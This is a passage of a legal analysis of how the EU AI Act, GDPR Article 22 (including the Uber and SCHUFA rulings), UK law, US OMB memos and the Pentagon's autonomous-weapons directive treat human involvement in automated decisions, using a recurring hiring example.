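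The amendments kept the registration of filtered systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in its recitals, but it reduces the information providers have to enter. Providers must still write an assessment beforehand and produce it on request, but someone outside the authorities who wants to challenge a classification will probably find less in the public entry than the original Act required.

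The new law also narrows the meaning of "safety component", the term that brings much of the AI in regulated products into the high-risk class. Annex III uses the same term for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. A component now fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

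For example, software that stops an industrial press when it detects a hand is a safety component. Software that adjusts the press's speed to save electricity is not, as long as a malfunction would not endanger the operator. The definition does not mention the operator's role, so it offers no explicit support to a provider who argues that a malfunction endangers nobody because an operator would press the stop button in time.

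The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU said the main reasons were late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their enforcement and assessment arrangements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

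The classification guidelines are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that a senior Commission official said the guidance had to provide legal certainty and needed more time. The Commission published a draft in May and took comments until 23 June. No final version appears to have followed by early December, so the Commission's reading of the filter is still provisional. The Commission can also add or modify the filter's conditions if there is reliable evidence that listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if reliable evidence shows that protecting people requires it.

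### Oversight as a duty

For systems that remain high-risk, the Act requires a person. Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the measures may be part of the software, such as a screen that displays the reasons for a score. Others may be steps for the deployer to take, such as a second check of certain cases. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

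- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This resembles the definition of meaningful human involvement, except that the Act does not mention time. Still, a deployer that gives an overseer 400 cases an hour would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

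These provisions mostly require that people be able to act. Article 14 does not require anyone to read every output before it takes effect, and it sets no minimum rate at which overseers must disagree with the software. In Baum and Laux's terms, it requires a switch rather than a gate. Whether people who can correct software use that power well is an empirical question, and the Act largely assumes that good design and training will ensure that they do.

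The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters more for staff who use other AI systems.

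For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Even then, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

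### The hiring process under the Act

The hiring software is high-risk in both versions. It filters applications and evaluates candidates, which are uses on the list, and its scores predict how well each applicant would do the job, which is profiling. The classification is the same whether the recruiter opens 100 applications, as in version A, or reads all 1,000, as in version B.

The software for version B would have difficulty meeting condition (b) or (c), because its score is a separate evaluation of the applicant. The recruiter grades each application before seeing the score, which resembles the completed human activity in those conditions, but the score does not refine that grade or compare it with earlier decisions. Even if the software met one of the conditions, the filter would not apply, because the software profiles applicants.

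Both versions therefore carry the same duties once the rules apply in December 2027. Assuming the firm bought the software, it is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. It must also tell all 1,000 applicants that it uses the system on them. Under Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's text, this duty covers systems that make decisions or "assist in making decisions", so the recruiter's involvement does not remove it.

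The versions differ in how easily the firm can show adequate oversight. In version B, the recruiter has read every application and can disregard any score. In version A, the recruiter cannot notice when the software wrongly rejects someone, because nobody opens the other 900 applications. The firm might fix this, for example, by giving the recruiter the power to reverse rejections and the time to check a sample of them every week. The Act does not specify how large the sample should be, though harmonised standards may eventually help with this.

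To avoid the high-risk duties, a firm would have to change what the software does. It could buy a program that only copies qualifications from CVs into a searchable database, and leave all the evaluation to the recruiter. The Commission reads the filter as exempting that program. If the firm later added a component that ranked the people in the database, the whole system would be high-risk.

### AI-written news and crime prediction

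In two other parts of the Act, a person's contribution can change which rule applies. One is Article 50(4), under which a deployer must disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. A local newspaper that has a chatbot write its report on the council's budget would have to label the report, unless the report has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

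Under Article 50(4), a newspaper need not disclose that AI wrote a report if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The provision does not specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor who skims the report for a minute might satisfy its wording. Editorial responsibility gives that editor a reason to be more careful, because the newspaper has to answer for a false claim much as it would if a reporter had written it. Readers may not learn that AI wrote the report, but they know whom to hold to account.

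The exception covers only text, so a newspaper that publishes a deepfake (an artificial image, recording or video that appears genuine) must disclose that it is artificial, even if its editors have approved it. A deepfake in a work that is evidently artistic or satirical needs only a more discreet disclosure. The exception also does not remove the chatbot provider's separate duty under Article 50(2) to mark generated output in a form that other software can detect.

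The duty to mark artificial output also depends on how much of the work the person did. The provider need not mark the output to the extent that its software only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. This exception covers a program that corrects the spelling in a reporter's article, but not one that writes 600 words from three facts the reporter typed.

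These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, well before the high-risk rules. The Commission published guidelines on them on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Under Article 50, the Commission must also encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling. If it finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules itself.

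The other provision concerns crime prediction, one of nine banned practices listed in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems whose assessment of the risk that a person will commit a crime is "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

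Suppose software rates a man as a high burglary risk based on his age, address and debts. The Act bars the police from using it, even if a detective reads the score before acting on it. If the detective has instead found the man's fingerprints at a burgled house and uses software to help assess whether he was involved, the ban does not apply, because the software supports a person who is already assessing evidence about a crime.

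Whether the ban applies depends on both human involvement and the facts, but mainly on the facts. In this provision, "solely" describes the evidence behind the prediction, so a police force cannot escape the ban simply by adding an officer. In the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the same word describes the absence of a person.

The software is still regulated when the ban does not apply. Annex III includes systems that assess whether particular people will offend or reoffend, and if the software profiles the suspect, the filter cannot exempt it. The detective's evidence moves the system from the banned class to the high-risk class, where Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee it.

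## Data protection law: decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers hiring and lending software whether or not that software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect, and losing the chance of a job is usually similarly significant. A decision can be automated without profiling anyone, as when a speeding fine is issued purely on a camera's evidence.

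The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition, so it protects people who never invoke it. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its leading judgment on the article, an organisation may take such a decision only if

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's interests, or
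- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

All of this depends on the word "solely". Suppose a lender's software turns down 1,000 online applicants. The lender needs one of the three exceptions, an explanation and staff to hear objections. On a literal reading, those duties would disappear if a clerk clicked "refuse" on each application before the decision went out, which would take two and a half hours at nine seconds a click. The rest of the GDPR applies either way, so the lender still needs a lawful reason to use the data and must let applicants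 see it.

### Guidance against token involvement

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in joint guidelines from 2017, usually known as WP251. They wrote that a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If its staff routinely apply the software's results without influencing them, its decisions still count as solely automated.

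*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the criteria for real involvement. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data, the controller should also record how far people take part and at what stage.

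Like the AI Act, these criteria don't mention time, though a clerk with nine seconds per case can't consider all the relevant data. They also contain no measure of influence, which is a harder problem. If a reviewer overrides the software in two cases out of 100, the reviewer may be rubber-stamping, or the software may have been right in the other 98, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. In its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

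One example in WP251 is more generous to firms than the rest. It contrasts an algorithm that refuses a loan and sends the answer automatically with a person who decides on the loan using a machine-produced profile. WP251 places only the algorithm's refusal under Article 22. The example doesn't cover a person who follows the profile every time.

### Uber's fraud reviews

Dutch courts judged a review process of this kind when four drivers sued Uber, whose European business is in Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated their accounts because it concluded they had committed fraud. The drivers asked for the information the GDPR grants to people who face automated decisions, including the logic behind those decisions. Uber replied that its decisions were not automated, because its staff had reviewed them.

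Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud, that specialists on a risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it permanently closed an account. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this description and found that the procedure involved real human intervention, so Article 22 did not apply to the deactivations.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence because the facts showed that the reviews were only a symbolic act. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers. The fourth driver had not shown enough to support the request. The court also held that Uber could not rely on trade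 secrets to withhold the explanation altogether.

Both courts considered the same written procedure from Uber. The appeal judges looked for evidence of what the reviewers had contributed in these cases and found little. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before cutting them off, and it did not explain what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The judges did not think agreement between two employees made up for this.

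WP251 doesn't mention talking to the person, but it is easy to see why the judges cared about it. A driver's location data might look like fraud because the phone lost its signal in a tunnel. Even conscientious reviewers will tend to reach the same conclusion as the software if they see only the data it used, and the driver is the one person likely to know about the tunnel.

The ruling also eases the complainant's usual burden of proving that a decision was based "solely" on automated processing, because the court held Uber's silence about its reviewers against the company. This fits the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

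UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports a separate case, in which the district court ordered Uber in April 2021 to reinstate other drivers within a week. Uber hadn't defended that case, so the order is weak evidence of how courts read "solely". The 2023 appeal rulings are stronger evidence. In parallel cases decided on the same day, the appeal court also treated several processes at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for the probability of fraud.

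### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In the Uber case, one company ran both the software and the review, but in lending, separate companies often handle the two. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates scores that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. Banks buy the scores and decide on the loans.

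A lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

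The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that SCHUFA's calculation could itself be the decision. It took the conditions of Article 22 in turn.

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but one of its recitals includes "a measure" that significantly affects a person. The judges held that the concept was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and a machine did the calculation.
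3. The effect has to be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU considered that significant enough.

The judges applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part. They considered the bank employee's role only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score mattered. SCHUFA may therefore fall under Article 22 even if a competent bank employee reads every application, provided that employee "draws strongly" on its score. After this ruling, Article 22 may apply even in WP251's example of a person who decides on the basis of a machine-made profile.

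The judges justified this partly by what would happen otherwise. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank alone took the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an account of its logic. The bank might owe her one, but it could not provide it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA weighs the factors. SCHUFA's scoring would also escape the limits and safeguards of Article 22, although it was automatic and had serious consequences for her. The judges called this a risk of circumvention and a "lacuna in legal protection".

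Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. A German statute on credit scores might provide the legal authorisation, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the statute regulates how firms use a score and not how an agency creates one. The CJEU added that any national law authorising such scoring would have to contain safeguards and comply with the rest of the GDPR.

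The phrase "draws strongly" is a weak point in the judgment. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the CJEU took its description of lending practice from the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU did not have to decide how much reliance on a score counts as strong. In a hypothetical example, one bank refuses 97 of every 100 people with a low score, while another asks for payslips and refuses 60. The same score might be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. SCHUFA's duties thus depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know and has some reason not to ask about.

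### Disputes after the SCHUFA ruling

German courts split on this point in 2024 and 2025. SCHUFA maintained that its scores mattered to lenders but were usually not the only basis for their decisions. The regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth nevertheless found in spring 2025 that it had broken Article 22, and awarded the claimants €1,000 and €3,000. Other courts dismissed similar claims because the claimants could not show that a particular company had rejected them mainly on the basis of the score. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, does not appear to have settled the question by the end of 2025.

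The dismissals show the limits of the CJEU's solution. It gave people a right against the agency, but a claimant may need evidence about the bank to use it, and a refusal letter that gives no reasons provides little.

A 2025 Austrian decision against the credit agency KSV1870 took a similar position to the CJEU's. In another Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

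In a simpler case in 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records. No human took part, so the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. The company had failed to explain the rejections properly when those applicants asked, as it had to do once Article 22 applied.

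### When software filters first and a person decides later

SCHUFA's score reached a person who could, at least in theory, disregard it. In many processes, software screens out some people before anyone reviews their cases. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), published two years before the SCHUFA judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed such multi-stage processes and found five complications in applying Article 22 to them. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

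| Complication | Hiring example |
|---|---|
| People take part in the process as a whole, but some of those affected get no human attention | The recruiter studies 100 applications, and software disposes of the other 900 |
| It is unclear which step is the decision | It might be the score, the cut-off, the invitation or the job offer |
| A step may count as significant because of what it could do to anyone, or only because of what it did to a particular person | The same score sends one applicant to the recruiter and ends another's chances |
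| An early automated step can close off results that a later reviewer might have chosen | The recruiter cannot invite someone whose application never appears on the screen |
| Attention to the last step can distract from earlier ones | The firm trains its interviewers and never checks how the software reads CVs |

A firm can use the second complication to its advantage by defining "the decision" as the choice of whom to hire, so that the 900 earlier rejections count only as preparation. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators would find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

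Under the SCHUFA judgment, an early step can be a decision in its own right if it largely determines what happens later. A cut-off that automatically rejects an applicant fully determines that applicant's result. The case for treating it as a decision is therefore stronger than it was for SCHUFA's score, because no person comes between the cut-off and the rejection. The judgment is less helpful for applicants who pass the filter and are rejected later, because the software's influence on their result is harder to trace.

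### The hiring process under Article 22

In version A, the 900 applicants below the cut-off have a strong claim that Article 22 applies to them. The GDPR's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Having the recruiter select all 900 names and click "confirm" would not weaken this claim, because the recruiter would still have no influence on the result.

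The firm could look for an exception. Consent is a poor basis, since applicants who want the job can hardly refuse, but necessity for a contract is more promising. WP251 accepts that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically to draw up a shortlist. The argument is much weaker with 1,000 applications, because a recruiter could read them all in about two weeks, as in version B. If the exception did apply, any of the 900 could ask for a person to look at their application. If one in ten did so, at five minutes each, the recruiter would need another seven and a half hours.

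The 60 people whom the recruiter rejected from the shortlist are in a different position. One minute is not long, but the recruiter rejected most of the applicants the software had ranked highest, which is good evidence that the recruiter had real influence. That evidence would be weaker if the screen showed only a score and a two-line summary, because the recruiter could not then have considered all the relevant data.

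Version B should fall outside Article 22. The recruiter has read everything, has the authority to decide and has recorded a grade that cannot have come from the score. The firm could still get into difficulty if the recruiter began to defer to the score. For example, if the grade and the score conflicted for 200 applicants and the recruiter followed the score for 195 of them, an applicant could use the firm's records to argue that the recruiter drew strongly on the score.

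It is uncertain whether the SCHUFA reasoning reaches that far. The gap in protection arose because one company held the explanation and another made the decision, whereas a firm that runs its own software does both. A similar gap arises if a supplier keeps the workings of the software secret from the firm. But such a supplier often processes data only on the firm's instructions, and in that case it isn't a controller as SCHUFA was. The applicant's claim would be against the firm, which would have to get the explanation from its supplier.

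If the recruiter is careful, version B therefore falls outside Article 22, but it is still high-risk under the AI Act because the software profiles applicants.

### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament wrote into statute roughly what the European authorities had put in non-binding guidance.

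The Act also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A manager who approves a dismissal because of a productivity score would find it harder to show meaningful involvement than one who investigated a complaint and checked the attendance records. This requirement resembles the CJEU's concern in SCHUFA with how strongly a person draws on a score, although British courts do not have to follow that judgment. Ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

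The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A firm that relies on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they did, much as Uber did.

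Whether a decision is based solely on automated processing matters less in British law than in EU law. Automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful in Britain, and the organisation no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent to justify them. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, the organisation must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

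A British firm could therefore run version A on ordinary data if it gave the 900 rejected applicants these safeguards. It would have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because doing so would save only the cost of the safeguards. But rejected applicants have to know about the right to human review and use it, whereas a prohibition protects them even if they do neither.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

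The EU may loosen its own rule on automated decisions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital legislation. It would rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which an organisation may make such decisions, instead of opening with a right not to be subject to them. The exceptions would stay, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026, which started out in the same package.

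That last change would matter in hiring. The best objection to version A in the EU is that a recruiter could have read the 1,000 applications in two weeks. Under the Commission's wording, the firm could answer that this was irrelevant, but it would still have to show that it needed the decision to enter into a contract, and to offer human intervention afterwards.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection is partly about emphasis, since the proposal keeps the same three grounds. But emphasis can influence how courts read exceptions. The CJEU relied on the "prohibition in principle" when it ruled against SCHUFA, and lawyers for a credit agency in a future case would point out that the legislature had changed the wording.

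The Council and the European Parliament, which must both agree on the law, have shown some resistance. The Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of the article, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written in March. In June, a joint draft from two Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

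The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027, after which the two can begin negotiating, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until they finish, the original Article 22 remains in force. Even the Commission's version would keep the word "solely", so the disputes over what a reviewer has to do would continue.

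## US federal executive policy: agency use of AI and autonomous weapons

The United States has no general federal law on AI like the AI Act. Instead, presidents and the offices that work for them write instructions to federal agencies. These instructions bind private firms only through government contracts, and a new president can withdraw them on the first day in office. The instructions still have to define AI, and they usually use one of two definitions that Congress wrote for other purposes.

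### Two definitions from Congress

The older definition is in section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a collection of AI definitions, reproduces the text. In condensed form, AI "includes"

1. systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data
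2. systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action
3. systems designed to think or act like a human
4. techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
5. systems designed to act rationally

The first item alone would leave out many supervised systems. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a program built from 300 hand-written medical rules to suggest diagnoses, and a doctor checks every suggestion. The program meets neither half of the item, because it doesn't learn and the doctor's oversight is significant. If the doctor stopped checking, the program could fall within the definition. The other four items keep coverage from depending on the doctor's checks, because they don't mention oversight, and diagnosis plainly involves human-like cognition.

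The newer definition, in the U.S. Code (2024) at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which borrowed the OECD's original wording. Congress added that AI systems use "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive their surroundings, build models and formulate options. The definition therefore treats a person who types in data or receives a recommendation as a normal part of how an AI system works, and human supervision, however close, does not exclude the software from it.

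The Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* accepts that this wording suited the 2020 act, which aimed to coordinate and promote AI work across government, but calls for a new definition. Section 238 had a similarly limited purpose, which was to organise the military's own AI work. Congress designed neither definition to settle when an agency has obligations to members of the public.

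### Which documents use which definition

| Document | Definition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Budget office memo M-24-10, March 2024 | Section 238(g) | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Budget office memo M-25-21, April 2025 | Section 238(g) | In force |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | In force |

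President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set out a broad federal policy on AI and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, to write rules for how agencies use AI. OMB did so in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

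The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used the definition in section 238(g) rather than the order's, because the AI in Government Act of 2020, under which it writes this guidance, uses that section. OMB therefore inherited the phrase about human oversight and dealt with the problem in a note on interpretation. Under M-24-10, the definition covers systems whatever their degree of autonomy, and "it includes systems that operate both with and without human oversight". OMB kept that note in M-25-21.

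OMB's other notes and the European Commission both exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. The hospital's 300-rule program is therefore excluded again because of how its authors built it, whether or not a doctor checks it. But OMB also wrote that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a hiring model based on logistic regression is AI for a US agency, though it may not be for a European firm.

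### High-impact AI and the "principal basis" test

Meeting the definition creates few duties by itself. The demanding ones apply to "high-impact AI". *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the guidance, which defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. This includes effects on civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and on access to education, housing, credit, employment or government services.

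An agency that puts AI software to a high-impact use must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give the people affected a way to appeal. If the agency can't manage the risks properly, it must stop using the software.

OMB specified that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But the more that person relies on other evidence, the less likely the AI output is to be a principal basis for the decision. Suppose two offices use the same software to flag loan applications for fraud. Staff in one office reject 95 of every 100 flagged applications without further checks. Staff in the other ask for bank records and clear 70 of every 100. The output is clearly a principal basis for the rejections in the first office, and probably only a reason to investigate in the second. The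 CJEU's "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA case would separate the two offices in much the same way.

The wording "a principal basis" means a decision can have more than one, so an agency can't avoid the test merely by showing that an official's interview notes counted as much as the score.

#### Who decides, and what a waiver does

Each agency decides whether its own use of AI is high-impact. OMB's memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, according to an employment law firm's summary, *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. An agency can still conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition in practice. Its Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint, sets up the process for these determinations and keeps a central record of them.

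Under a waiver, the use stays high-impact, but the Chief AI Officer excuses it from one or more of the required practices. The officer must first conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that particular system, that the practice would increase risks to rights or safety overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary of it. A determination that a use isn't high-impact removes all of the required practices, so an agency that finds them burdensome has more to gain from a determination than from a waiver.

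One advantage of this arrangement over the EU's filter is that an agency can look at what its own staff do with the output, while a European provider classifies its product before anyone has used it. Both have the same weakness, because the body that decides would also have to do the extra work.

#### What the inventories show

Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that 11 selected agencies had listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The government-wide inventory for 2024 contained more than 2,100 uses, and agencies had identified about 350 of these as affecting people's rights or safety.

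Those labels came from M-24-10, which had separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that M-25-21 merged them. The older memo's test also depended on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision, so the figures give some idea of how agencies apply that test.

The figure of one in six is hard to interpret. It could be low because much government software summarises documents or answers questions from staff, and nobody loses a benefit because of it. But it would also be low if agencies readily concluded that their officials, not the software, were the basis for decisions. An outsider would need to know how often officials depart from the software's output, which a list of uses doesn't show. The memo doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

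The principal-basis test is vague, and critics can fairly object that it gives agencies a reason to emphasise their officials' role, however small. OMB defends the test as proportionate. A test that covered every output an official might glance at would require impact assessments for search tools, and agencies would either neglect the paperwork or stop using the tools. The presumptions for sensitive uses also put some of the burden on agencies, which must justify excluding a listed use. These arguments defend the test's wording reasonably well, but they are weaker as a defence of letting each agency apply it.

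### A federal agency that hires

If the firm in the recruitment example were a federal agency, its software would be AI under section 238(g) because it learned from past hiring records. Hiring is also among the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

In version A, the score is the only basis for rejecting the 900 applicants whose applications nobody opens. The agency could not credibly argue that this use falls outside the class, even though the recruiter works on the other 100 applications. It would have to test the software, watch for errors and offer rejected applicants a human review where appropriate.

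In version B, the agency can argue that the score is not a principal basis for the result, and it can check this against evidence. The recruiter grades all 1,000 applicants before seeing any score, so the agency can work out whom the recruiter would have invited on the grades alone. If 37 of the 40 invitations would have been the same, the score changed only three and is hardly a principal basis. If only 15 would have been the same, the score probably is a principal basis. The agency would have to record its conclusion, and it might need to repeat the comparison if the recruiter started to defer to the software.

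The AI Act treats both versions alike, but under M-25-21 the same software could be high-impact in one office and not in another. Applicants have little power to contest the classification, because the memo is addressed to agencies and gives applicants no obvious right to sue. They would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### Autonomous weapons and the operator's role

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the human role part of its definitions by classifying weapons according to what the operator does after switching them on. The directive was first issued in 2012. In it, selecting a target means identifying a person, an object or a specific group to attack, and engaging a target means attacking it.

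| Class | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets itself | Required, with narrow exceptions |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Required, unless the weapon serves certain defensive purposes |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group of targets | Not required |

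Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. In Baum and Laux's terms, their operator is a switch, while the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon is a gate. Under the directive, a gate is enough to avoid the senior review, but a switch is enough only if the weapon is defending a base, a vehicle or a vessel and targets objects such as incoming missiles, not people. When the weapon protects a site or a crewed platform, the attack must also leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. A human who had to approve each shot at 30 incoming missiles would be too slow.

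The review has two stages. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both stages. Among other things, the officials verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link, don't need the review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

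#### How one drone can belong to three classes

A hypothetical drone that can recognise tanks could fall into any of three categories, and the three versions might differ only in a software setting. The drone is semi-autonomous if an operator looks at the image of a particular tank and orders the attack. It is operator-supervised if it chooses the tank and the operator has ten seconds to call off the attack. This version needs senior review because attacking tanks is not one of the exempt defensive purposes. The drone is fully autonomous if it chooses and attacks tanks without a radio link.

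The Defense Department anticipated part of this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review, and the semi-autonomous exemption applies only if no mode is "intended" to work autonomously. But a weapon's intended use is easier to change than its design. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of military doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. Anduril's publicity describes an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. If a military stopped requiring that decision, the same drone would count as autonomous. Under the directive, that change should prompt a fresh review, but outsiders would have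 trouble finding out whether one took place.

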